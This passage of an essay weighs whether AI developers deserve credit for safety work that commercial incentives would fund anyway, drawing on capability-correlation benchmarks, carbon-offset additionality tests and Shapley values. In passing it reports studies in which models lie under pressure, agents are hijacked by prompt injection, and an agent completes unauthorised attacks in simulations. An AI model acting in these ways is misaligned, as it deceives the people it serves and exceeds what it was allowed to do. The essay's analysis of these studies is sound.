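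Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own. On the day trading began, Amodei seemed to promise more. He wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Taken literally, this is close to the pledge the company had removed nine months earlier, because it makes no exception for a competitor that is catching up. But Anthropic will decide for itself how much confidence is enough, and it has told investors that its ability to measure alignment may get worse.

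## How to tell whether work would have been funded anyway

We can't observe what Anthropic would spend on safety if it cared only about money, so anyone checking a developer's claim to credit has to rely on indirect evidence. One approach is to compare many models and see which kinds of safety improve as models become more capable. Another is to borrow the questions used to decide whether a wind farm qualifies for carbon offsets, such as whether it would have been profitable without the offset money. A third is to see which safety work a company keeps funding once the work becomes expensive.

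### Does safety improve along with capability?

If a kind of safety improves whenever models become more capable, a company will improve it just by building better products and can claim little credit for it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in safety benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety.

They first needed a single number for each model's capability, so they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled every test to have the same average and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

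capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. A test whose results rise and fall with most of the others gets a large weight. This one combination captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model at the time, scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They set up all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

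| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of reply people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −31.4% |
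| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated so closely with capability that a company could have raised its scores just by training a bigger model. One of these, with a correlation of 77.7%, was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that some researchers had used to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to measure capability.

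The result can also depend on how researchers score a test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which matters for hallucination because a well-calibrated model knows when to admit ignorance. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. One measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the other, which isolates the calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, the Brier score is:

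(share correct − confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

A lower score is better. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A model that assigns 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time is overconfident but scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A company that published only this measure could present the second model as better at judging its own limits, when it scores better only because it answers more questions correctly.

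### Improvements that come free and improvements that sell

A high correlation suggests that a company would have got the improvement without a safety project. If the correlation is low, the company might still have paid for one. A faster car doesn't automatically have better brakes, but car makers fit good brakes because customers wouldn't buy a car without them.

Prompt injection is the AI equivalent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, and more capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. Somebody therefore has to pay for resistance to these attacks, but a selfish developer would do so because business customers want it.

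A high correlation can also mislead, because companies may have paid for the improvement. The more capable models usually came later and from richer companies, which could also afford more safety training. If capability and safety spending rose together, safety would appear to follow from capability even if the spending had caused all of the improvement. For biological knowledge, the correlation is −87.5%, but it would weaken and might turn positive if the developers of the best models began to remove that knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again whenever training methods change.

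*RSI Arena* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. AI agents trained ten chat models for a task whose instructions did not mention safety. Three of these models refused only 54%, 63% and 64% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for a model that NVIDIA had trained to follow instructions. All three also gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model they were trained from. However, nine of the ten were more honest than NVIDIA's model in a test of whether they would lie under pressure.

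Some safety can appear without anyone asking for it, but a willingness to refuse harmful requests may disappear unless it is explicitly requested. However, the agents had no customers to lose and no lawyers to warn them about lawsuits. The experiment shows what can happen when the instructions leave out safety, whereas even a selfish company would have included at least some.

### What later studies found

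Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the broad finding that capability helps with some kinds of safety and not others, but they make the individual figures look less reliable.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares some authors with *Safetywashing*, revisits truthfulness by separating what a model knows from whether it will lie. It puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement that could mislead its readers, then asks about the same fact without pressure to find out what the model believes. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), but honesty fell (−59.9%). A company therefore can't assume that a new model is more honest just because it knows more facts.

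Hallucination divides in a similar way. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger models knew more but did not consistently hallucinate less. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested what models do when a programmer asks for code that can't exist. When the request was impossible in theory, the hallucination rate was 84% among the smallest models and 32% among the largest. But when the request named a plausible-sounding software package that did not exist, even the largest models invented code for it 85% of the time in the two hardest categories. A model can use reasoning to recognize a logical impossibility, but not to find out whether someone has published a particular package.

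Results for agents conflict. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models that followed instructions better generally also planned long computer tasks more safely, though it excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found almost no relation between safety and general quality (a correlation of about 0.10).

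Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily such a figure can arise by chance. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 2024 study had a larger sample of 26 chat models, but several came from the same families, so they weren't 26 independent pieces of evidence.

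Wang and colleagues also found scoring rules that reward the wrong thing. One benchmark asks models to say whether an agent's recorded behaviour was safe, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models tested. Another counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

The study's most useful result for judging companies is that models from different developers differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Capability scores can't explain those differences, so the developers' choices are a likely cause. This agrees with the UK institute's view that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort and resources. But a study of this kind can't show why a developer made the effort.

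### The questions that carbon-offset schemes ask

Offset schemes have had to judge the reasons for other people's spending for years. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, a wind farm in a developing country could earn carbon credits and sell them to polluters, who could then emit more themselves. This only made sense if the farm needed the credits in order to exist. UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, written for the UN body that ran the scheme, told applicants to go through four steps:

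- list the realistic alternatives to the project that comply with the law;
- analyse whether the project would be a good investment without the credits;
- identify any barriers that would otherwise stop it;
- check whether similar projects are already common practice.

The investment step matters most for AI. UNFCCC's *Draft revised tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* required the applicant to show that the project was not already the most financially attractive option. A separate UNFCCC tool, which also covers how to choose the baseline, begins with a check of whether the project is the first of its kind.

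These rules worked badly. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India and estimated that at least 52% of approved credits went to projects that very likely would have gone ahead anyway. India was supposed to be a favourable case. Calel and colleagues note in an earlier draft that people had expected the scheme to increase development there significantly.

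According to a summary from the London School of Economics (LSE), the researchers looked for unsubsidised wind farms in the same place, from the same year, that were strictly less profitable than a subsidised one. If a farm with an expected return of 9% went ahead without credits, a nearby farm with an expected return of 11% before credits would presumably have gone ahead too. The estimate is a minimum because some farms that did not need the credits lacked a less profitable unsubsidised neighbour for comparison.

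Mistakes of this kind can raise emissions as well as waste money. If polluters buy 100 credits, each allowing an extra tonne of emissions, and 52 of those credits came from farms that would have existed anyway, the scheme prevented at most 48 tonnes elsewhere, so total emissions rise by at least 52 tonnes. Safety credit could have a similar effect if a government let a company release riskier models in return for safety work that it was going to do anyway.

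### Asking AI developers the same questions

The legal question is the easiest of the offset questions to answer. The classifier Anthropic trained in June 2026 to get Fable 5 back on sale fails the legal test. The answer is less clear when a company starts work a few months before it expects a new law.

Answering the investment question requires the company's own forecasts, and a company that wants credit has a reason to make its safety work look expensive. The offset scheme had the same weakness, because applicants supplied the data and the outside auditors could check the documents but not what the applicant would have done without the credits. A forecast is better evidence if the company wrote it before anyone was offering credit, or would rather have kept it quiet. Anthropic's warning that its retention rule could hurt its business is fairly good evidence by this standard, although publishing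 the warning may also have helped its reputation.

Safety credit is also harder to subtract than an offset. An auditor can remove the money from an offset from the accounts and see whether the project still makes a profit, but safety credit reaches a company through extra customers and keener recruits. The two tests can also give different answers. Suppose a developer runs a safety project only because a better grade will help its sales. The project passes the offset test, since it would not be profitable without the credit. It fails the counterfactual criterion, because the commercial baseline includes reputation, so the company would fund the project anyway. The offset test is more useful to the organisation that awards the grade, since it shows whether the grade has any effect. A donor needs the counterfactual criterion, because a project that the company will fund for its reputation doesn't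 need a donation.

A barrier is weak evidence that work would have gone unfunded, because almost any research team, including one that works on a profitable product, can truthfully say that it lacks computing power or skilled people.

Comparing a project with common practice is more informative, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare, whereas Calel and colleagues had more than 1,000 wind farms. The comparison can also penalise a company that others copy. If Dario Amodei is right that Anthropic's interpretability work inspired some rivals to start their own, Anthropic's influence made its own work look more ordinary. Exempting first-of-their-kind projects would protect pioneers, but a company may also go first because it expects to make the most money that way.

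The method that Calel and colleagues used could in principle work on AI companies. Suppose a developer sells no products to hospitals and seems unconcerned about its failing safety grade, yet spends heavily on reducing hallucination. A developer that does sell to hospitals has more to gain from the same work, so it would presumably have done the work without any concern for safety. This reasoning can show that work would have been funded anyway, but the lack of such a comparison doesn't show that work is additional, because a suitable developer to compare against may not exist. The method also requires a way to tell which company has more to gain. Wind speeds and turbine prices give a reasonable estimate of a wind farm's profits, but there is no similarly simple way to estimate how much a company gains from its safety team.

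VoxDev warns that the Paris Agreement's market rules and new schemes in China and India resemble earlier ones and risk repeating their failures. Anyone who designs a target for safety spending could easily make the same mistakes.

### What a company keeps funding when it gets expensive

A company can easily promise to fund safety work while it has money and computing power to spare. When capabilities become more profitable, each dollar spent on safety gives up more profit, and a selfish company will cut that spending. The invented company cut its safety spending from 100 to 50 when the return on capabilities rose from $2 to $3 per dollar. If a real company in that position had kept spending 100, half of its spending would have become additional.

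In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. No customer was asking for this research, so it seemed to be the kind of work that a purely commercial company would neglect.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

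The promise was too vague for outsiders to tell exactly how far behind OpenAI was, since it set no yearly schedule and less than one of the four years had passed. It was also smaller than it sounded. For example, 20,000 chips reserved for the team would be 20% of the 100,000 OpenAI might have secured by July 2023, but only 2.5% of the 800,000 it might have four years later. The evidence came mainly from people who had left or were unhappy, though they were the ones in a position to know.

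The shortfall suggests that the research was worth less to OpenAI than its products were. This strengthens the case for crediting the part it did fund, because the company evidently had profitable uses for those chips. But a selfish company might also have made the promise, since it brought publicity and helped with recruitment, and then supplied just enough computing power to keep the researchers from leaving. OpenAI therefore deserves little credit for the promise, and deserves credit for the work only to the extent that it supplied more computing power than that.

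Pressure can make safety work more valuable to a company as well as more expensive. OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring in the summer of 2026, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, monitoring protected both the company and everyone else. A company's persistence with safety work is evidence of more than self-interest only if the work has become more expensive without also becoming more valuable to the company.

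A cut can also mislead, because a company may end a project that is finished or was a bad idea. A company with plenty of cash may keep a useless project out of habit. Outsiders would need to see budgets from before and after the pressure began, but they usually have to rely on leaks.

### Applying the tests to the cases

No single test gives a clear answer for every kind of work. The table below gives a rough judgement for each kind, based on the evidence.

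| Kind of work | Improves with capability? | Would it pay without safety credit? | Common among developers? | Legal pressure | Behaviour under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing hallucination | Knowledge does, admitting ignorance often doesn't | Yes, for medicine, law and finance | Yes | Some, from liability | OpenAI let launches go ahead without a hallucination threshold |
| Reducing sycophancy | No, it got worse in the 2024 study | Only for blatant flattery and some business uses | Weakly | Wrongful-death lawsuits | OpenAI launched a flattering model despite testers' doubts |
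| Resisting prompt injection | Only weakly | Yes | Yes, with uneven results | Customers' duties to protect data | Little evidence |
| Safeguards against misuse | Not reliably | Partly, as insurance | Very uneven | Strong for Fable 5 | Anthropic accepted wide filters but softened its retention rule |
| Making agents reliable | Studies disagree | Yes | Yes, especially since July 2026 | Growing | OpenAI cancelled one model, then released another with a related fault |
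| Research with no obvious customer | Mostly unmeasured | Rarely, except through recruitment | Uneven | Little | OpenAI reportedly fell far short of its 20% pledge |

The tests conflict most clearly on prompt injection. Work on it would get a lot of credit if low correlation with capability were enough, but the investment and common-practice tests both place it in the baseline. The investment test should take precedence here, because the criterion is whether a selfish company would have paid for the work, and the low correlation shows only that the work required funding.

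The tests conflict less on hallucination than they first appear to. Some errors become less common as models become more capable, and customers will pay to reduce many of the others. Both are reasons to include the work in the baseline. A programmer who tries to install a package that doesn't exist is likely to complain, so the 85% failure rate probably reflects how hard the problem is, not a lack of customers willing to pay for a fix. Teaching a model to admit ignorance when its users would rather have a guess may still be an exception.

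Misuse safeguards do well on the correlation test because making a model more capable doesn't produce them, and large differences between developers show that strong safeguards are not yet common practice. But the suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a powerful selfish reason to have them. The tests can therefore show that companies make real choices about safeguards, but not how many of those choices went beyond what the companies needed to protect themselves.

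Even the correlation test gives inconsistent results for agents. *LPS-Bench* links capability to safer planning, but GPT-6 Astra completed far more unauthorised attacks in the UK institute's simulations than its less capable predecessor. Customers want reliable agents whether or not safety improves with capability, so most work on agent safety would be funded anyway.

The tests give the most consistent results for mild sycophancy. Greater capability does not appear to remove it, most consumers will not pay to remove it, and developers have not often removed it. The main doubt is whether the negative correlation from 2024 still holds for newer models. The investment test also suggests that research with no obvious customer would not have been funded anyway, but many subjects of that research have no established benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and hidden backdoors for that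 reason, so their method can't be used on some of the work most likely to deserve credit.

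## Whether only work beyond commercial incentives should earn credit

Even if an auditor could read every budget and private message at a frontier developer and identify exactly which safety work went beyond what commercial incentives would have produced, people would still disagree about whether the rest deserved any credit.

### Why commercial work might earn nothing

The best argument for the counterfactual criterion is that money for safety research is scarce. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. One would reduce false medical answers and is worth 50, but hospitals will pay for it this year if the donor doesn't. The other would study how agents from rival developers behave together. It is worth only 20, but nobody else is likely to fund it. If the donor chooses the second project, the world gets both, worth 70 in total, rather than the 50 it would get if he chose the first.

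Graders, journalists and recruits can't examine everything a developer does, so praise is also scarce. If a developer can earn it by improving its product, it has less reason to do anything harder.

The criterion also prevents a company from counting spending on product quality as a sacrifice. A restaurant that keeps rats out of its kitchen protects its diners, but this isn't a charitable contribution to public health. If a developer reports everything it spends on reducing hallucinations, preventing prompt injection and making agents reliable as its contribution to safety, the total may mostly reflect what its customers demand.

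Management scholars have drawn a similar line in other industries. McWilliams and Siegel (2001), in *Corporate social responsibility*, defined the term as action that appears to do some social good beyond the firm's own interests and what the law requires. Obeying the law never counts under this definition, but it can count under the counterfactual criterion. If a government never enforced a rule on testing, a selfish developer might ignore it, so a developer that obeyed would be doing additional work.

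Despite that definition, McWilliams and Siegel soon brought profit back into the subject, predicting a firm's level of social responsibility from factors such as its size, its advertising and its customers' incomes. In *Green Management Matters Only If It Yields More Green*, Siegel explains that under their model each firm can find its optimal level by comparing costs and benefits. He argues that managers of publicly traded firms should adopt green practices only if these ultimately increase profits or shareholders' wealth. Applied to AI, his argument would leave a listed developer with no safety work to do beyond what serves those ends, although Anthropic's legal form obliges it to consider other people's interests as well.

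Other definitions of corporate social responsibility require a clearer separation from profit. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) defines it as "sacrificing profits in the social interest". *When is CSR Theft* (Packard, Mendenhall and Terjesen, 2025) defines it as activities unrelated to the firm's economic activities. A biology filter broader than a developer's own interests require would lose money and protect the public, so it fits the 2008 definition. But the filter is part of a product the developer sells, so on a literal reading of the 2025 definition it might not count, whereas a donation to an orchestra would. The 2025 definition therefore suits AI poorly, because most of what a developer can do for safety concerns its own models.

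Kant discusses a version of this problem in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, where a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Kant denies that this shows honesty on principle, because the shopkeeper's own advantage required it. In *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, Velleman (2012) finds it puzzling that doing one's duty should have a special value only when one doesn't want to do it. Kant was judging the shopkeeper's motive, whereas the counterfactual criterion depends on what a selfish shopkeeper would have charged. A shopkeeper who kept fair prices out of duty in a town where cheats soon went bankrupt would satisfy Kant but earn no credit under the criterion.

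### Why it might earn credit anyway

In Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges a child a fair price, the child benefits whatever the shopkeeper's reasons. People who mainly want fewer accidents can therefore argue that credit should depend on how much harm is prevented. Otherwise, a developer with a dangerous product and a generous safety research programme could rank above one whose product rarely hurts anyone.

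Withholding credit for commercially motivated work could also reduce the amount of safety work. Suppose a selfish developer spends 100 on safety, and 10 of that is worthwhile to it only because a better grade attracts customers and recruits. The criterion gives no credit for the 10, because it belongs to the commercial baseline. But if every grader adopted the criterion, the 10 would no longer improve the developer's grade, and the developer would have no reason to spend it.

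Work can also go beyond self-interest without being useful. Reinhardt and colleagues mention that in 1989 Occidental Petroleum spent $120 million, slightly less than half its yearly profit, on an art museum named after its 91-year-old chief executive. A Delaware court let the decision stand. The museum was probably not the most profitable use of the money, but most people would think better of an oil company that spent the same amount on preventing explosions, even if the safer refineries eventually paid for themselves. Under the criterion, developers should therefore earn credit only for what their additional work achieves, not just for spending money unprofitably.

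The practical objection is that outsiders can't observe the baseline, and companies can mislead them about it. According to Siegel, managers are unlikely to reveal practical motives such as promotion or cost control, because some employees and community groups dislike hearing about profit in this context. Reinhardt and colleagues point out that managers can also justify a choice that reduces profits by claiming it is profitable. American managers have a legal reason to do this, since courts rarely overrule a decision that managers can plausibly connect to the firm's long-term interests.

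The criterion would give companies further reasons to behave strategically. A developer might delay a sensible repair until someone agreed to count it as additional. It might also oppose a law requiring what it already does, because the law would raise its baseline and end its credit. Reinhardt and colleagues describe the opposite tactic, in which a firm does more than the law requires to encourage stricter rules that its less adaptable rivals will struggle to meet. Firms using either tactic would look unusually responsible for a while.

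Experience with voluntary environmental schemes also suggests caution. Reinhardt and colleagues report that firms with poor environmental records were more likely to join them, as were large and prominent firms. In 1989 the American chemical industry's association set up a scheme that required each participating plant to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice. It was largely ineffective because it gave firms little incentive to comply. Giving credit for joining such a scheme would have risked rewarding the companies that most needed better publicity.

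These problems are a good reason to give credit for additional work only where the evidence is fairly strong, and to publish the uncertainty. They don't show that the distinction is meaningless. A company can also manipulate a rule that counts all safety work, by moving ordinary engineering into the safety budget.

### When everyone else catches up

If only work beyond commercial incentives earns credit, a company can lose credit by making safety profitable. Suppose a developer spends 130 a year on safety and a selfish developer in its position would spend 100, so it earns credit for 30. It then writes a standard for testing agents and persuades large customers to require it from every supplier. A selfish developer would now also have to spend 130, so the company's credit falls to zero even though it still spends 130 on the same work.

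If the company's four rivals were each spending 100 and now spend 130 too, the industry's total rises from 530 to 650. An annual grade based on additional work would fall for the company that caused the improvement. Had the company kept its tests secret, it would have kept its credit of 30, and its rivals would together be spending 120 less. A developer that cared about the grade would have good reason to keep its rivals from adopting its best practices.

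The objection is serious because governments want good practice to spread. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged regulators to use the best commitments any company had made to help set standards for all companies. Under the counterfactual criterion, a developer would stop earning credit for its commitment on the day it became the legal minimum.

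A defender of the criterion can reply, as with a campaign that teaches customers to value safety, that promoting the standard was a separate project and that the developer may deserve credit for the 120 its rivals now spend each year. The developer may also deserve some credit for making its own 30 more secure, since a new chief executive can no longer cut that spending without losing customers.

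A grader who publishes every year needs a simpler solution. They could keep the old baseline of 100 for, say, three years after the standard arrived, which would give the developer 90 in credit over that time. A fixed period would give too much credit if customers were about to demand the tests anyway, and too little if they would not have thought of them for a decade. Even so, a predictable rule would give developers much less reason to keep good practices secret.

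### When a project has two causes

The criterion compares what happened with what would have happened without one cause. This can give strange results when there is more than one cause. Suppose a developer funds a project worth 100. Its customers want the project and its leaders are committed to it for the public's sake, and either reason alone would have been enough.

If the leaders had not cared, customer demand would still have paid for the project, and if the customers had not cared, the leaders would have funded it. By the simple test, neither group made a difference, so both get zero credit and the 100 seems to have no cause. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus at roughly the same time, so neither made a difference by this test.

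Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from the mathematics of cooperation that considers every order in which the causes could have arrived. It works out how much each cause adds when its turn comes, then takes the average. With two causes there are only two orders, so the leaders' share is:

½ × (what they add if they come first) + ½ × (what they add if they come second)

When either cause is enough on its own, the leaders add 100 if they come first and nothing if they come second. Their share is the average of the two, 50, and the customers' share is the same.

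Now suppose the project needs both causes, perhaps because customers will pay only half the cost and the leaders will approve only the other half. Without either group there would be no project, so the simple test gives 100 to the leaders and 100 to the customers, a total of 200 for a project worth 100. Under the Shapley method, the first cause to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so the average is again 50 each.

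Most real projects are probably somewhere in between. If customers alone would have supported a small version worth 60, and the leaders alone one worth 20, the results are as follows:

| Situation | Simple test: customers | Simple test: leaders | Shapley: customers | Shapley: leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cause is enough | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both causes are needed | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
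| Customers alone 60, leaders alone 20 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

The Shapley shares always add up to the value of the project, which makes them attractive for dividing praise. They are especially useful for dividing blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first release alone does all the damage, a loss of 10 million. Nobody caused harm by the simple test, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley method assigns each person a tenth of the harm, or 1 million.

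AI developers sometimes excuse building a dangerous system by saying that a rival would build it if they did not. Someone who denies a developer credit for safety work that would have happened anyway should, to be consistent, also excuse the developer for harm that would have happened anyway. Few critics of the developers would accept that. They could instead use the simple counterfactual test to decide where money should go, and some way of dividing responsibility among contributors to assign credit and blame.

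The first two rows of the table show a weakness of the Shapley method, which gives the leaders 50 whether they were essential or unnecessary. The shares also depend on how people group the causes. If the customers are split into hospitals and banks, and demand from either group would have been enough, there are three sufficient causes and each gets about 33. The leaders' share falls by a third only because the customers are described in more detail. Sempere finds the same problem when he splits the Indian government into ten agencies that must all cooperate on a vaccination campaign.

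*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* nevertheless calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation (its main concern is people who claim too much credit). That claim is too strong if the aim is to choose a project. Suppose a donor can support either a project worth 100 that customers will fund anyway or an unrelated one worth 40 that nobody else will fund. A donor who wanted the largest Shapley share would choose the first and get 50, splitting the credit equally with the customers, even though supporting that project adds nothing and supporting the other would add 40.

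The simple test can also mislead donors who don't talk to one another. Sempere describes twenty people who can either join a project worth 100, which fails if anyone is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each expects the others to join, each counts her own impact as 100 and joins too, so together they achieve 100 instead of the 200 they would have achieved separately. Shapley shares avoid this mistake because they credit each person with only 5 for the joint project, less than the 10 she would get for a separate one. Donors could also avoid it by comparing whole plans before anyone commits money.

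### A third of the research budget

Once someone sets a target for safety spending, how to count safety work becomes a practical question. Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to the funding for capabilities, although with a third going to safety and ethical use, capabilities would get twice as much if they received the rest of the budget.

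Bengio and colleagues list honesty, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-enabled attacks among their research areas. Customers already pay for some of this work, and the proposal does not exclude it. Bengio and colleagues were mostly worried that too little safety research was happening, since they estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The most natural reading is therefore that all work in these areas counts, including work with a commercial incentive.

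Two invented developers show what difference the rule makes. Each spends $9 billion a year on research, so a third is $3 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| All safety research | 3.0 (33%) | 2.0 (22%) |
| Commercial baseline | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Additional work | 0.6 (7%) | 1.2 (13%) |
| Safety research needed for a third to be additional | 5.4 (60%) | 3.8 (42%) |

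If all safety work counts, A meets the target and B does not. But A may not have changed anything, because 80% of its safety research would have happened anyway. It could also have been well short of the target and met it by relabeling a billion dollars of ordinary reliability work as safety, or by moving capabilities work from the research budget to product development, which would lower the amount needed to reach a third.

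If only additional work counts, both developers fail, but B comes closer. To comply, A would have to spend 60% of its research budget on safety, compared with 42% for B, because A's customers demand more safety. A's target would rise further if they demanded even more, and a company could lower its target by selling to customers who cared less about safety. That would make it a bad rule even if regulators could measure the baseline perfectly.

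The third option is to report both figures. A would announce that it spends 33% of its research budget on safety and estimates that about a fifth of that spending is additional. Because nobody can know the baseline exactly, an honest report would give a range for the additional amount, perhaps $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion. Readers could then see that A does more safety research overall, but that B probably does more that its customers did not ask for.

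None of the three rules ensures that a developer covers the whole list. Developer A could spend all $3 billion on honesty and robustness and do nothing about the areas with no customers. Requiring developers to spend at least a small amount in every area would be a cruder way to protect neglected research, but inspectors could check it without guessing what a selfish company would have done. They would still have to decide which work belonged in each area.

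A target for safety's share of the budget also leaves open what the developer gives up to meet it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the one-third proposal with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, and asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. Gan's model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, so safety is about 9% of all research. If computing power stands in for money, the developer can raise that to a third in two ways. It could move computing power from capabilities research to safety, leaving about 37% for capabilities and 18% for safety, or it could keep capabilities at 50% and raise safety to 25% by cutting customers' share from 45% to 25%. The developer would report that a third of its research was on safety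 in either case, but only the first option would slow its work on capabilities.

### Who should use which rule

A donor should count only what his own gift would add. A project can go beyond the developer's commercial incentives and still need no donation if committed leaders have already agreed to pay for it. The donor doesn't need to decide who deserves praise, so he can ignore the Shapley value unless he is coordinating with other donors.

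A grader should report total safety and work beyond commercial incentives separately. The main grade should cover all the safety a developer achieves, because its readers want to know how dangerous the products are and because the hope of a good grade motivates some of the work. A second assessment could cover work the developer probably would not have done out of commercial interest, with the evidence for and against that judgment. The Future of Life Institute's index already grades existential safety separately from current harms, which is a similar division because few customers pay for research on losing control of AI. With a single combined grade, a developer could make up for having no such research by reducing hallucination.

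A regulator who sets a minimum standard should count all effective safety work. The regulator in Gan's model tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting delay and loss of service to customers, and doesn't consider the developer's motives. However, Gan finds that committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside only if safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. Much commercially useful safety work does advance them, and Gan accepts that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. A regulator should therefore revise the share as evidence comes in.

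The baseline matters more when a government offers something in return for safety work. If it gave developers a tax credit worth 20% of their spending on safety research, Developer A would receive $600 million, of which $480 million would reward research it was going to do anyway. A credit limited to areas that companies neglect would waste less money.

Someone choosing a job needs both figures. Total spending shows whether she would have enough computing power and colleagues to do useful work. The amount of work beyond commercial incentives is better evidence of what her employer will do when safety becomes expensive. She should also find out whether the company or its employees are giving up money for that work. Reinhardt and colleagues note that employees may accept lower pay because they believe in a firm's work, although the evidence that socially responsible firms pay less is inconclusive.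 If a safety team exists only because its members accept lower salaries, they deserve much of the credit that the company receives.

A candidate's own contribution is a separate matter. If three equally good candidates apply for a post worth 100 and have no other useful work to do, each gets zero credit under the simple counterfactual test, because either of the others could have filled the post. Under Sempere's method, each candidate gets about 8 and the organisation gets 75, since the post could not exist without the organisation. Neither number is enough to decide whether a candidate should apply, because that depends on what she would do differently from the other two.
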